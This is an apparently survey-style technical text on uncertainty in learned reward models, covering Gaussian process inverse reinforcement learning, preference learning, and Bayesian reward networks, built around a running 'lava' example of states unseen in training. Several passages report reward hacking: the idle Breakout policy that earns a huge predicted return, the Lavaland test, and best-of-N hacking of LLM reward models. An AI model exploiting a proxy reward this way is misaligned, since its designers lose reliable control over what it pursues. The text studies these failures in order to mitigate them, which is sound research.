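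The linear reward model is a special case of a Gaussian process. If the weights are independent with variance 1, the covariance between two rewards is φ(x)·φ(x′), and using that as the kernel reproduces the linear model exactly. In the color example, lava's kernel values with grass and dirt are 0 and 0.5. The subtracted term equals lava's entire prior variance of 1, so the learner predicts +0.4 with no uncertainty. With indicator features, both kernel values are 0, so nothing is subtracted and the variance stays at 1.

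Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, trace such overconfidence to the fact that a kernel built from m features allows only m linearly independent functions. Other kernels correspond to infinitely many features. The most common of these is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

where the lengthscale ℓ is roughly how far the state must move before the reward can change much. This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between x and x′. As x moves away from all the rated states, every entry of k goes to 0. The mean then returns to 0 and the variance to the prior variance, which is what an engineer would want for lava. But lava has to be far away, as measured by the lengthscale.

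### How the lengthscale changes the answer for lava

In color space, grass is (0, 1), dirt is (0.5, 0.5) and lava is (1, 0). The squared distance is 0.5 between grass and dirt, 0.5 between dirt and lava, and 2 between grass and lava. Take exact ratings of −0.2 for grass and +0.1 for dirt, and a prior variance of 1. Writing t = exp(−1/2ℓ²), the formulas above simplify to

```
variance of lava  =  (1 − t)² (1 + t)
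mean of lava      =  √t (1 + t) · r(dirt)  −  t · r(grass)
```

| Lengthscale | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.07 | 0.92 | −1.77 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.38 | 0.075 | +0.23 |
| 10 | +0.40 | 0.007 | +0.38 |

Dirt scores +0.10 at every lengthscale because its rating is exact. A pessimistic robot that subtracts two standard deviations avoids lava up to a lengthscale of about 2.2 and prefers it to dirt beyond that. As the lengthscale grows, t approaches 1, the variance approaches zero, and the mean approaches 2r(dirt) − r(grass), which is the color learner's extrapolation.

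Engineers often choose the lengthscale by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the ratings averaged over all the functions in the prior. With the prior variance fixed at 1, the best lengthscale for the two ratings is about 2.3, because both ratings are small compared with the prior standard deviation, which is more likely if the function varies slowly. Lava then scores +0.12 after the subtraction, so the robot drives into it. If the engineer fits the prior variance as well, the best lengthscale drops to zero, lava scores −0.32, and the robot stays away. Two ratings are too few to determine how quickly reward changes with color, so the robot's behavior depends on whether the prior variance is fixed or fitted. A larger dataset would determine that rate, but only for the region that people have rated.

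More data can also reduce the learner's uncertainty about lava even when none of the new ratings are near it. At a lengthscale of 1, adding one exact rating of the color halfway between grass and dirt lowers lava's standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.29, even though that color is farther from lava than dirt is. This happens because the squared-exponential kernel assumes functions so smooth that their exact values along one stretch of a line determine them on the rest of the line. With enough exact ratings between grass and dirt, lava's variance would therefore go to zero.

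A rougher kernel avoids this. Under the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), only the nearest rated color on the line affects the estimate for lava. At a lengthscale of 1, lava's standard deviation stays at 0.87 however many colors between grass and dirt people rate.

### GPIRL

People seldom rate states one by one, and an algorithm that learns from demonstrations observes only actions. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, adapted Gaussian processes to this case with an algorithm called GPIRL. It uses the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator, in which the probability of action a in state s is

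```
P(a | s)  =  exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a)   =  r(s) + γ · (expected V of the next state)
V(s)      =  log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)
```

Q is the long-run value of taking the action, and γ discounts future rewards. The demonstrator almost always picks the best action when it is worth much more than the others, and picks almost at random when all actions have similar value. Multiplying the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions gives the likelihood of a reward function.

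GPIRL represents the reward function by its values u at a limited set of states, the inducing points. Levine and colleagues used every state in the demonstrations, plus some random ones. The rewards of all other states follow from u by the formula for the posterior mean. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²),

where β is the overall variance and each feature j has its own relevance weight λ_j. A relevance weight is one over a squared lengthscale, so a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the reward. The algorithm searches for the u, β and λ that maximize the log likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log prior probability of u and the kernel settings.

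Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer color. The features are distances to the nearest object of each color. The true reward is positive within 3 cells of one outer color and 2 cells of another, negative where only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The other colors don't affect the reward. No linear function of the distances can represent this reward. The algorithms learned from eight-step demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much true reward each learned policy lost compared with the best policy.

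With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's reward functions led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and the policies stayed good as the number of colors rose to 12. The learned rewards also transferred well to four new random maps. In a highway simulation where the driver had to slow down near police, GPIRL was modestly better than earlier methods on the training roads with discrete features, but much better on new roads.

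These transfer tests show that GPIRL found the right features. They give little information about states that are unseen in the way lava is, because the new maps rearranged the same kinds of objects and introduced no new colors.

### Where GPIRL loses the variance

Given the rewards u at the inducing points, the reward of any other state is still uncertain. It has a Gaussian distribution, with the mean and variance from the posterior formulas. Computing the likelihood of the demonstrations would require integrating over this distribution, and the integral has no closed form. Levine and colleagues therefore set the variance to zero, which removes the integral. In a new environment, GPIRL uses only the posterior mean to predict each state's reward. If grass and dirt are the inducing points and the lengthscale is 1, it would predict +0.25 for lava and drop the standard deviation of 0.50.

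A method can set the variance to zero during training and still use a nonzero variance for new states. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen compare two approximations for ordinary regression that both treat the training rewards as exact functions of u. The first also treats rewards in new states this way and gives unreasonably small variances. The second uses the exact conditional distribution for new states. It predicts the same means with a similar amount of computation, but its variance grows back to the prior variance far from the inducing points.

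Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance in future work, either for a "conservative" policy that avoids uncertain regions or for telling the expert where more demonstrations are needed. Restoring the conditional variance would help, but it would leave two gaps. GPIRL keeps only the most probable u, so the variance would not include uncertainty about the rewards at the inducing points. And some inducing points are random states that no demonstration visited. If one of them were a lava cell, the algorithm would treat lava's reward as known. To close both gaps, the learner needs a posterior over u, which Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen's formula includes as a further term.

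### A feature that never varies in training

Relevance weights create another danger, even for a learner that reports its variance. Suppose lava matches dirt in every feature except one, which is 0 in all the training states and 1 in lava. Call its relevance weight λ and take β = 1. For every training state x,

k(x, lava) = exp(−λ/2) · k(x, dirt).

The list k for lava is therefore exp(−λ/2) times the column of K that belongs to dirt. If the reward of dirt is known exactly, substituting this into the posterior formulas gives

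```
mean of lava      =  exp(−λ/2) · r(dirt)
variance of lava  =  1 − exp(−λ)
```

The other training states don't affect the standard deviation, which is 0.80 at λ = 1, 0.31 at λ = 0.1 and 0.10 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0, the model doesn't distinguish lava from dirt.

Since the feature has the same value in every training state, its weight λ drops out of the kernel between them, and the demonstrations fit equally well whatever λ is. GPIRL also adds a penalty of log(λ + 1) for each feature to encourage sparse weights. The best value is therefore λ = 0, which makes the learner ignore the only feature that could have distinguished lava from the training states.

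GPIRL's full objective makes this less certain. Levine and colleagues assume slight noise in the positions of the inducing points to keep K invertible. This noise multiplies the kernel between any two different points by exp(−0.005 × the sum of all relevance weights), so λ affects the training kernel after all. Another prior term, −½ tr(K⁻²), penalizes inducing points that are almost perfectly correlated. Raising λ makes them less correlated, so this term favors a larger λ, while the sparsity penalty and the Gaussian process's −½ log|K| term favor a smaller one.

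Whether λ = 0 is a local optimum depends on how crowded the inducing points are. With two inducing points that have identical features and rewards near zero, it is a local optimum if the other relevance weights add up to more than 0.5. With ten such pairs, far apart from one another, the sum must exceed 5. Both thresholds assume that the algorithm fits β, and ignore the small effect of λ on the fit to the demonstrations. Below these thresholds, the objective pushes λ up and lava becomes uncertain again. So GPIRL may keep the feature, but only because some training states are near-duplicates, regardless of whether lava is dangerous.

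An engineer could set a minimum for every relevance weight. Reward estimates would then become uncertain after any change in a previously constant feature, including a harmless change such as a different sky color. Inverse reward design's caution has the same drawback.

### Learning from comparisons

For pairwise choices, the standard approach comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They put a Gaussian process prior on the reward f and assume that each comparison adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to both rewards. The probability that a person prefers v to u is then

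Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / √2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so they use the Laplace approximation, centered on the most probable rewards. Finding these is a convex problem, so there are no inferior local optima to get stuck in. The cost grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, which may be far smaller than the number of comparisons.

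For a new pair r and s, the predicted probability that a person prefers r is

Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / √(2σ² + v)),

where μ_r and μ_s are the posterior means and v is the posterior variance of the difference between the two rewards. Here 2σ² is aleatoric and v is epistemic, so an engineer can check v to interpret a prediction of 50%.

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel treats a vote for dirt over grass as weaker evidence for lava over dirt than the linear color learner does. Suppose people's votes establish that dirt's reward is 0.3 higher than grass's. At a lengthscale of 1, the Gaussian process predicts that lava's reward is 0.13 higher than dirt's, with a standard deviation of 0.60. At a lengthscale of 0.25, it predicts that lava's reward is 0.15 lower than dirt's, with a standard deviation of 1.22. At this shorter lengthscale, the votes raise the estimate for dirt, but lava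 is too far away for its estimate to rise too.

Chu and Ghahramani also allow a relevance weight for each feature, which they fit by maximizing the marginal likelihood without a sparsity penalty. If a feature is constant in training, its weight has no effect on the marginal likelihood and stays at its starting value. In the example above, an engineer who accepts a default starting value of 1 sets lava's standard deviation to 0.80, probably without noticing.

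Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, applied the approach to demonstrations. They treat each demonstrated action as preferred to the alternatives in that state and compare the actions by their long-run value. Like GPIRL, their method estimates the single most probable reward function.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) kept the variance and used it to choose questions. The robot asks people to compare the two trajectories with the highest expected information gain, the same criterion as in active inverse reward design. If the robot can show trajectories that include lava, a short lengthscale will lead it to ask about lava, while the linear color learner's expected information gain from that question would be zero.

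In their user study, ten people taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a score that only the person knew. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward always peaks at the edge of the range, so it can't give a target in the middle the highest score. After 15 actively chosen questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's answers to random test questions. A linear model with actively chosen questions and a Gaussian process with random ones each predicted 62%. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 on average, against 3.4 for the linear model and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions. The test shots came from the same range as the training shots, so the study tested flexibility and efficient questioning but not behavior in unseen states.

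Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of an arbitrary reference point at zero. This choice matters when the variance is used for pessimism. With their kernel, the prior variance is exactly 0 at that point and rises toward 1 away from it. They argue that this adds no assumption, since any reward function can be shifted to pass through zero there without changing the preferences it implies. Reward functions can be shifted this way, but fixing the point still changes the prior. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel gives the difference in reward between two states far apart a variance of 2, and fixing one of them at zero halves it. If the arbitrary point happens to be lava, the variance of lava's reward is zero before anyone has answered a question. As with inverse reward design, a pessimistic planner should therefore measure rewards against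 something familiar.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A stationary kernel assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tests its method on a task where this is false. In binary world, every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's features are the nine colors in its 3 × 3 neighborhood. The reward is +1 if four of the nine are blue, −1 if five are blue, and 0 otherwise. Changing a single color can therefore reverse the reward, and two neighborhoods with almost nothing in common can have the same reward.

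The deep Gaussian process model has two layers. One set of Gaussian processes maps the features to a few latent coordinates, and another Gaussian process maps those coordinates to the reward. States with the same reward can then be close together in the latent space. With 128 demonstrations, the deep model recovered the rewards in binary world much more accurately than GPIRL, and it did significantly better on new maps. It also outperformed GPIRL in objectworld.

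The model passes some uncertainty between its layers during training, which helps to prevent overfitting. But Jin and colleagues follow GPIRL in setting the conditional variance of the reward to zero. They describe a full Bayesian prediction for new states, then use point estimates for the latent coordinates and the reward because the integral takes a lot of computation.

Even restoring the variance of the top layer might not help with lava. The lower layer is also a Gaussian process with mean zero, so for an input far from all its inducing points, the point estimate of every latent coordinate is close to 0. If some training states also have latent coordinates near 0, the top layer gives lava a small variance because its input is close to theirs. The prediction therefore has to propagate the lower layer's uncertainty to the top layer. Jin and colleagues mention that appending the original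 features to the latent ones can make training more stable. This would also place lava far from the training states in the top layer's input space.

### Many features, and recent uses

Exact Gaussian process regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases. In 2005, Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen put the practical limit at a few thousand cases. Using m inducing points for n cases reduces the time to about nm², but the inducing points still have to cover the range of feature values, which becomes difficult with many features. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features for similar reasons, and say that using raw trajectories is often unrealistic.

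GPIRL also requires a lot of computation because it plans over the whole environment for every candidate reward. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids this by considering only the shape of the reward near the demonstrations. The method works in high-dimensional control tasks and has a Gaussian process version. It assumes only that each demonstration is better than small variations on it, so the data carry even less information about distant states.

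Faster computers would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a single lengthscale may not let the learner both generalize between ordinary states and stay uncertain about lava. Suppose a state has 50 independent features, as many as the raw observations in Lavaland, each with variance 1. Two ordinary states are then typically at a squared distance of about 100. At a lengthscale of 1, their correlation is exp(−50), so the learner is as unsure about a new patch of grass as it is about lava. Raising the squared lengthscale to 50 increases the correlation to 0.37, which lets the learner generalize. But then the reward estimate for a state that differs from an exactly rated one by 1 in a single feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.14. If that feature is the one that identifies lava, the learner will be fairly confident about lava's reward. Relevance weights could in principle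 solve this by emphasizing the right feature, but the learner can't infer a feature's relevance from training data in which it never varied.

In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) instead use kernels to estimate the likelihood of demonstrations, with data from other tasks whose rewards are known. They prove that their posterior concentrates on the set of reward functions equivalent to the true one, but this does not imply certainty about every state. If lava can't be reached in the task, reward functions that differ only on lava explain the demonstrations equally well, and the proof gives no reason to expect the posterior to concentrate on the correct one.

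Most recent work with Gaussian process rewards has been limited to low-dimensional problems. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines people's preferences with numerical measurements to tune controllers by Bayesian optimization, which uses a model of the objective to pick the next setting to try. Such methods usually favor uncertain settings because trying them is informative. This is reasonable in a supervised experiment, but a robot near lava should avoid options whose reward is uncertain.

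*DT-PBO* (2025) still presents Chu and Ghahramani's model, with a zero-mean prior and a Laplace approximation, as the usual way to learn preferences. It proposes a decision tree as a more interpretable alternative. A tree can't split on a feature that was constant in training, so in the relevance-weight example it would put lava in the same leaf as dirt.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) keeps a posterior over the reward and uses it to choose questions. To make inference manageable, it approximates the squared-exponential kernel with random Fourier features, a finite set of randomly chosen waves. The reward is then a weighted sum of these waves, and only the weights are unknown. This model can approximate a stationary kernel closely while data are scarce. But the waves do not shrink away from the data, so once enough comparisons have determined all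 the weights, the variance is close to zero everywhere, including in states that nobody has compared.

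## Uncertainty over the weights of a neural reward network

Linear reward models depend on an engineer's choice of features, and Gaussian processes depend on the choice of a kernel. A neural network instead learns its own features from raw inputs such as camera images or text.

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the network's weights. But a network usually has far more weights than the data can determine, so many settings fit the same human choices. Two of them may assign similar rewards to grass and dirt but completely different rewards to lava. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior distribution over the weights, so its predictive variance should be large wherever the settings that fit the data predict different rewards. In principle, this identifies rewards that the data don't determine, even in states no one anticipated, such as lava.

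Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network. A common approximation is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, combined with a reward that is linear in the weights near μ:

```
r_θ(x)  ≈  r_μ(x) + g(x)·(θ − μ)
Var     =  g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)
```

The gradient g(x) lists how much the reward of x changes when each weight changes slightly. The formula is the linear model's variance formula with g(x) in place of the hand-built features. Uncertainty about lava therefore depends on whether lava's gradient points in a direction that the training data leave undetermined.

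### Why a ReLU network is linear far from its data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switching boundaries divide the input space into finitely many regions, all of them convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. Now take an input x and move outward along the ray αx. If the ray left a region and later came back, the line between the two visits would run outside the region, which convexity rules out. The ray therefore visits each region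 at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, it enters a last one and stays there, and from then on

r(αx) = uα + c.

Unless the slope u is zero, the reward rises or falls without limit as α grows. The probability that a person prefers αx to a familiar state with reward r₀ is logistic(uα + c − r₀), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so this probability tends to 1 or 0. Hein and colleagues proved that the equivalent result holds for classifiers in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same slopes in the outer region.

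Image classifiers also become overconfident when random noise images are multiplied by a growing factor α. The median factor at which the network became 99.9% confident of some class was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits, but for CIFAR-100 it was still only 9.9. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, cannot remove the problem because the scores remain linear in α.

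Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

The architecture causes this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network made of Gaussian bumps centered on the training points assigns almost equal probability to every class far from those points. It resembles a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, whose mean returns to zero far from the data.

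### What a Gaussian posterior changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyzed what happens when the weights have a Gaussian distribution. In the outer region, the gradient g(αx) grows in proportion to α, just as the reward does. Ignoring constants, the reward at distance α then has mean mα and standard deviation sα. With a standard approximation for averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian, the confidence is

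```
logistic( mα / √(1 + (π/8)·s²α²) )   →   logistic( m / (s·√(π/8)) )
```

as α grows. This limit is below 1 whenever s is above 0. With a mean slope of 2, the confidence is:

| Distance α | s = 0 (no posterior) | s = 1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.96 | 0.999996 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9999999 |

Without the approximation, the average tends to the posterior probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.977 for s = 1. Far from the data, the model is therefore as confident in its preference as it is in the sign of the slope. A sharper posterior raises this limit, and once the sign is certain, averaging over the posterior barely changes the model's confidence.

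The color learner from the lava example is a simple case of this, because ReLU units would pass its nonnegative colors on unchanged. After 100 ratings each of grass and dirt, its slope toward lava is +0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which gives a limit of 0.94. After 10,000 ratings the limit is nearly 1, although nobody has rated anything like lava.

Pessimism has the same weakness, because subtracting k standard deviations gives a score of α(2 − ks), which still rises without bound as α grows if k is less than 2/s. For the score to fall instead, k must exceed 2 when s = 1 and 10 when s = 0.2. With a smaller k, a planner that maximizes the pessimistic score goes as far from the data as it can.

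Kristiadi and colleagues prove upper limits on the confidence, both for a posterior over all the weights and for one over only the last layer. The last-layer limit is

logistic( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min) ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the combination of weights that the data determine best. The guarantee therefore becomes weak as soon as the data determine any one combination well. For the color learner with 100 ratings of each terrain, it says only that the confidence is at most 0.9996.

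In experiments from 2020, using a posterior over the weights made classifiers less confident on extreme inputs. Ordinary two-class networks were on average 98.8% to 100% confident about noise images scaled up 100 times. A Laplace approximation of the posterior over the last layer's weights lowered this to between 51% and 68%. With ten digit classes and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the network with the last-layer approximation was still 99.9% confident, while one with an approximation covering all layers was 56% confident.

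The benefit was smaller for realistic unfamiliar images. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given photographs of house numbers, the last-layer posterior lowered its average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. But it also lowered confidence on familiar images, so it hardly helped to tell the two apart. The probability that a random familiar image got higher confidence than a random house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

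These results also depended on the prior. A larger prior variance lowers confidence everywhere, and tuning it on familiar data doesn't show how to set it for distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore tuned it partly on uniform noise, which made the tests on scaled noise easier. In the two-class digit task, average confidence on real test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

### A variance that outgrows the mean

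The standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean to remove the remaining overconfidence. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the problem to the network's finite number of ReLU features and add infinitely many more.

In one dimension, the added features are max(0, x − c), with the starting points c spread evenly from zero outward. Each feature has an independent random weight with mean zero. At position x only the features with c below x are active, so more of them contribute as x grows. If the starting points are packed ever more densely while the total variance per unit of length stays at τ², the variance of the sum is

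τ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3.

A mirror image of this construction covers negative x, and when the input has several coordinates, the method averages their variances. The engineer adds the resulting Gaussian process to the trained network's output. The process has zero mean, so the network's predictions stay the same. If the engineer centers and scales the data to lie near the origin, the added variance there is negligible, and the network needs no retraining.

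The mean reward then grows like α but the standard deviation grows like α^1.5, so preference confidence tends to 0.5 in every direction. The pessimistic score eventually falls for any positive k.

The pessimistic score can still rise over a long distance before it falls. For example, with the mean slope of 2, s = 0.2, k = 2 and an added variance of 0.01α³, the score peaks at about 27 when α is 43 and drops below zero only when α exceeds 96. Without the added variance, the score would be 1.6α and have no maximum. A planner that maximizes the corrected score would still travel 43 units from the data, so the engineer's choice of τ matters as much as the theorem.

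In the terrain example, suppose the engineer centers the colors on the midpoint between grass and dirt. Lava is then three times as far from the origin as grass or dirt, so the correction adds 27 times as much variance for lava as for either of them. After 10,000 ratings, a robot that subtracts two standard deviations will prefer dirt to lava only if the correction adds a standard deviation of at least about 0.19 for lava. A correction of that size adds only 0.04 for dirt, so the method could work well here.

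The added variance would work less well for new combinations of familiar values, because it depends on each coordinate separately. In the Lavaland reward-hacking test, for example, each sensor's reading of lava was familiar and only the combination was new, so the added variance would be no larger for this combination than for ordinary cells. Kristiadi and colleagues also describe a version that adds the Gaussian process to the network's internal representations, which might give such a combination more variance if the network has learned to represent it.

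### Bayesian REX and the idle player

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) presents Bayesian REX, an algorithm that learns from ranked demonstrations without planning for every candidate reward. It trains a reward network on the rankings, then freezes all but the network's last layer. The reward is again w·φ(s), but now φ(s) is a list of 65 learned features.

A trajectory's predicted return is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features. The algorithm computes Φ once per demonstration, so checking a new w against the rankings takes only a few multiplications. Brown and Niekum drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a single sample in standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours.

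They tested the posterior on the Atari game Breakout with a policy that never releases the ball. It scores nothing, but the game runs until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. If the reward network gives a small positive reward at each step, this policy gets an enormous return. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, repeated the test with a revised version of the algorithm and an idle run of 7,000 steps. The table shows each policy's true score, its mean predicted return and the 5th percentile of its predicted returns:

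| Policy | 2019: score, mean, 5th percentile | 2020: score, mean, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained player | 2.2, 0.8, −1.7 | 1.9, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Strongest partly trained player | 43.8, 21.5, 11.6 | 41.2, 13.9, 6.2 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 419.7, 2030.4, 75.7 | 401.0, 98.2, −370.2 |
| Idle | 0, 6256.2, −134.9 | 0, 41.2, 1.0 |

In 2019, the idle policy had by far the highest mean return but the lowest 5th percentile, so a cautious user would have rejected it. The margin was narrower than it looks from the 5th percentile of −134.9. An idle run repeats much the same features at every step, so the mean and standard deviation of its return both grow in proportion to its length, as they do along the ray αx. If the predicted returns were roughly Gaussian, only about 5.4% of the sampled reward functions gave idling a negative return. The 10th percentile would then have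 been around +1,300, and a user who ranked policies by it would have put idling first.

Results were worse in the 2020 test, where the idle policy's 5th percentile was above that of the weakest player and far above that of the best policy. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy looked risky because the demonstrations, which scored at most 32, never hit the top layers of bricks. Uncertainty about something new was appropriate, but a pessimistic ranking would have discarded the policy that played best. Adding one ranked run each of the idle policy and the best policy to the data fixed both errors. The idle policy's mean fell to −5.0, and the best policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1. On another game, Beam Rider, the original rankings alone gave the idle policy a 5th percentile of −1557.1.

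### What a last-layer posterior cannot express

A last-layer posterior treats the learned features as known. If the frozen layers give lava and dirt the same features, the posterior can't represent any uncertainty about the difference in their rewards. Training on rankings makes this more likely, because the network can discard distinctions that don't help predict the rankings without increasing its loss.

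A single hidden unit is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose one input of the network is 1 for lava and 0 in every training state, and a ReLU unit receives only this input. Call the unit's incoming weight b and its outgoing weight w, so that it adds w·max(0, b) to lava's reward. The training data carry no information about either weight. If both have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's contribution to lava's standard deviation is:

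| Posterior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Exact, over both weights | 0.71 |
| Laplace approximation, centered on b = w = 0 | 0 |
| Last layer only, with b frozen at 0 | 0 |
| Last layer only, with b frozen at 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Last layer only, with b frozen at −0.7 | 0 |

A last-layer posterior can therefore be uncertain about lava, but only if a frozen unit responds to it. Networks start from random weights, so in a wide layer some units probably will. However, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pulls unused weights toward zero and gradually removes these chance responses.

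Covering all layers does not guarantee uncertainty in unseen states either. The Laplace approximation in the second row includes both weights but still gives no uncertainty. This is because the gradient is zero when both weights are zero, since changing either one alone does not affect the reward. The exact posterior does better here, although exact weight posteriors can do harm in other new conditions.

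A network can still be confident on unseen inputs after its last layer is replaced with a Gaussian process, because the kernel still compares learned features. When Kristiadi and colleagues tried this, confidence on noise scaled by a large factor fell to between 43% and 59%. But a network trained on CIFAR-100 was still 73% confident on images of house numbers, compared with 81% on its own test images.

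Brown and Niekum suspected that the posterior ranked policies poorly in some games because the features were overfitted to the rankings. The 2020 version of Bayesian REX therefore also trains the network to reconstruct frames, predict the next frame, infer the player's action and estimate the time between two frames. These tasks make the features keep information that the rankings alone would not require. However, the tasks use only frames from the demonstrations, so they don't train the network to represent things that never appear there, such as lava.

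### Adapters and subspaces

Between one layer and the whole network, there are several ways to choose which weights stay uncertain. Developers often adapt a language model with LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply a Laplace approximation to these small matrices after training an ordinary reward model. The covariance is

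Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹,

where H measures how sharply the fit to the human comparisons worsens as the weights change, and 1/λ is the prior variance. Weight combinations that don't affect the comparisons keep the prior variance. The gradient formula then gives a variance Λ for each response, including responses nobody has compared.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that lowering the reward by either k√Λ or kΛ reduced reward hacking in best-of-N selection. The two penalties behave very differently far from the data. In the ReLU example, Λ = s²α², so subtracting kΛ gives a score of 2α − ks²α², which eventually falls as α grows for any positive k, even without the cubic correction. With s = 0.2 and k = 1, the score peaks at α = 25 and is negative beyond α = 50. If more data reduce s to 0.02, the peak moves to α = 2,500, so a value of k that is large enough for a small dataset may be too small for a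 large one.

The ReLU theorems don't carry over directly to language models, because a sentence can't be multiplied by α and the layers of a language model usually rescale their activations. Freezing weights still leaves out some uncertainty, though. Laplace-LoRA treats all the pretrained weights as known, so if two responses have the same internal representations in every adapted layer, it assigns no uncertainty to the difference between their rewards.

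*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is in use. This could help if someone can supply an example of the new kind of state, which is difficult in the lava case.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the posterior to 200 directions in weight space. They write the weights as

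θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* comes from a short warm-up training run, A is a fixed matrix and z is a list of 200 unknown numbers. After each human comparison, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates a Gaussian belief about z. In their main experiments, the reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 comparisons with simulated answers.

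Across 12 robot-control and navigation tasks, the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as ensembles, dropout (which randomly switches off units), a Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. In a test on one task, it had the lowest calibration error: its predicted probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies. But the test comparisons came from the same collections of trajectories as the training ones, so these results don't show how the method behaves in unseen states. Zhou and Biyik leave reward hacking to future work and say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as foundation models.

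The choice of A matters for states like lava. By default, A's columns are the directions in which the weights vary most across snapshots from the warm-up run. A weight attached to an input that is always zero in the warm-up data gets no gradient, so the optimizer doesn't move it. The snapshots therefore contain almost no variation in the weights that would determine lava's reward.

Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which performed as well or better when the subspace was large enough. With random directions, z affects every weight, so lava's reward does vary with z. Each comparison narrows the belief in one direction, so 60 comparisons leave at least 140 of the 200 directions as uncertain as before. But thousands of comparisons could determine all 200 numbers, and the model would then become confident about lava too, as with random Fourier features.

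### Networks that output a variance

Other methods skip the weight posterior and train a network to output a distribution directly. This is a form of variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for the closest match to the true posterior.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) developed such a method, AVRIL, in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and a second outputs the action values Q. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely under Q, keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and keeps the rewards implied by Q plausible under that distribution. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts the objective to language models.

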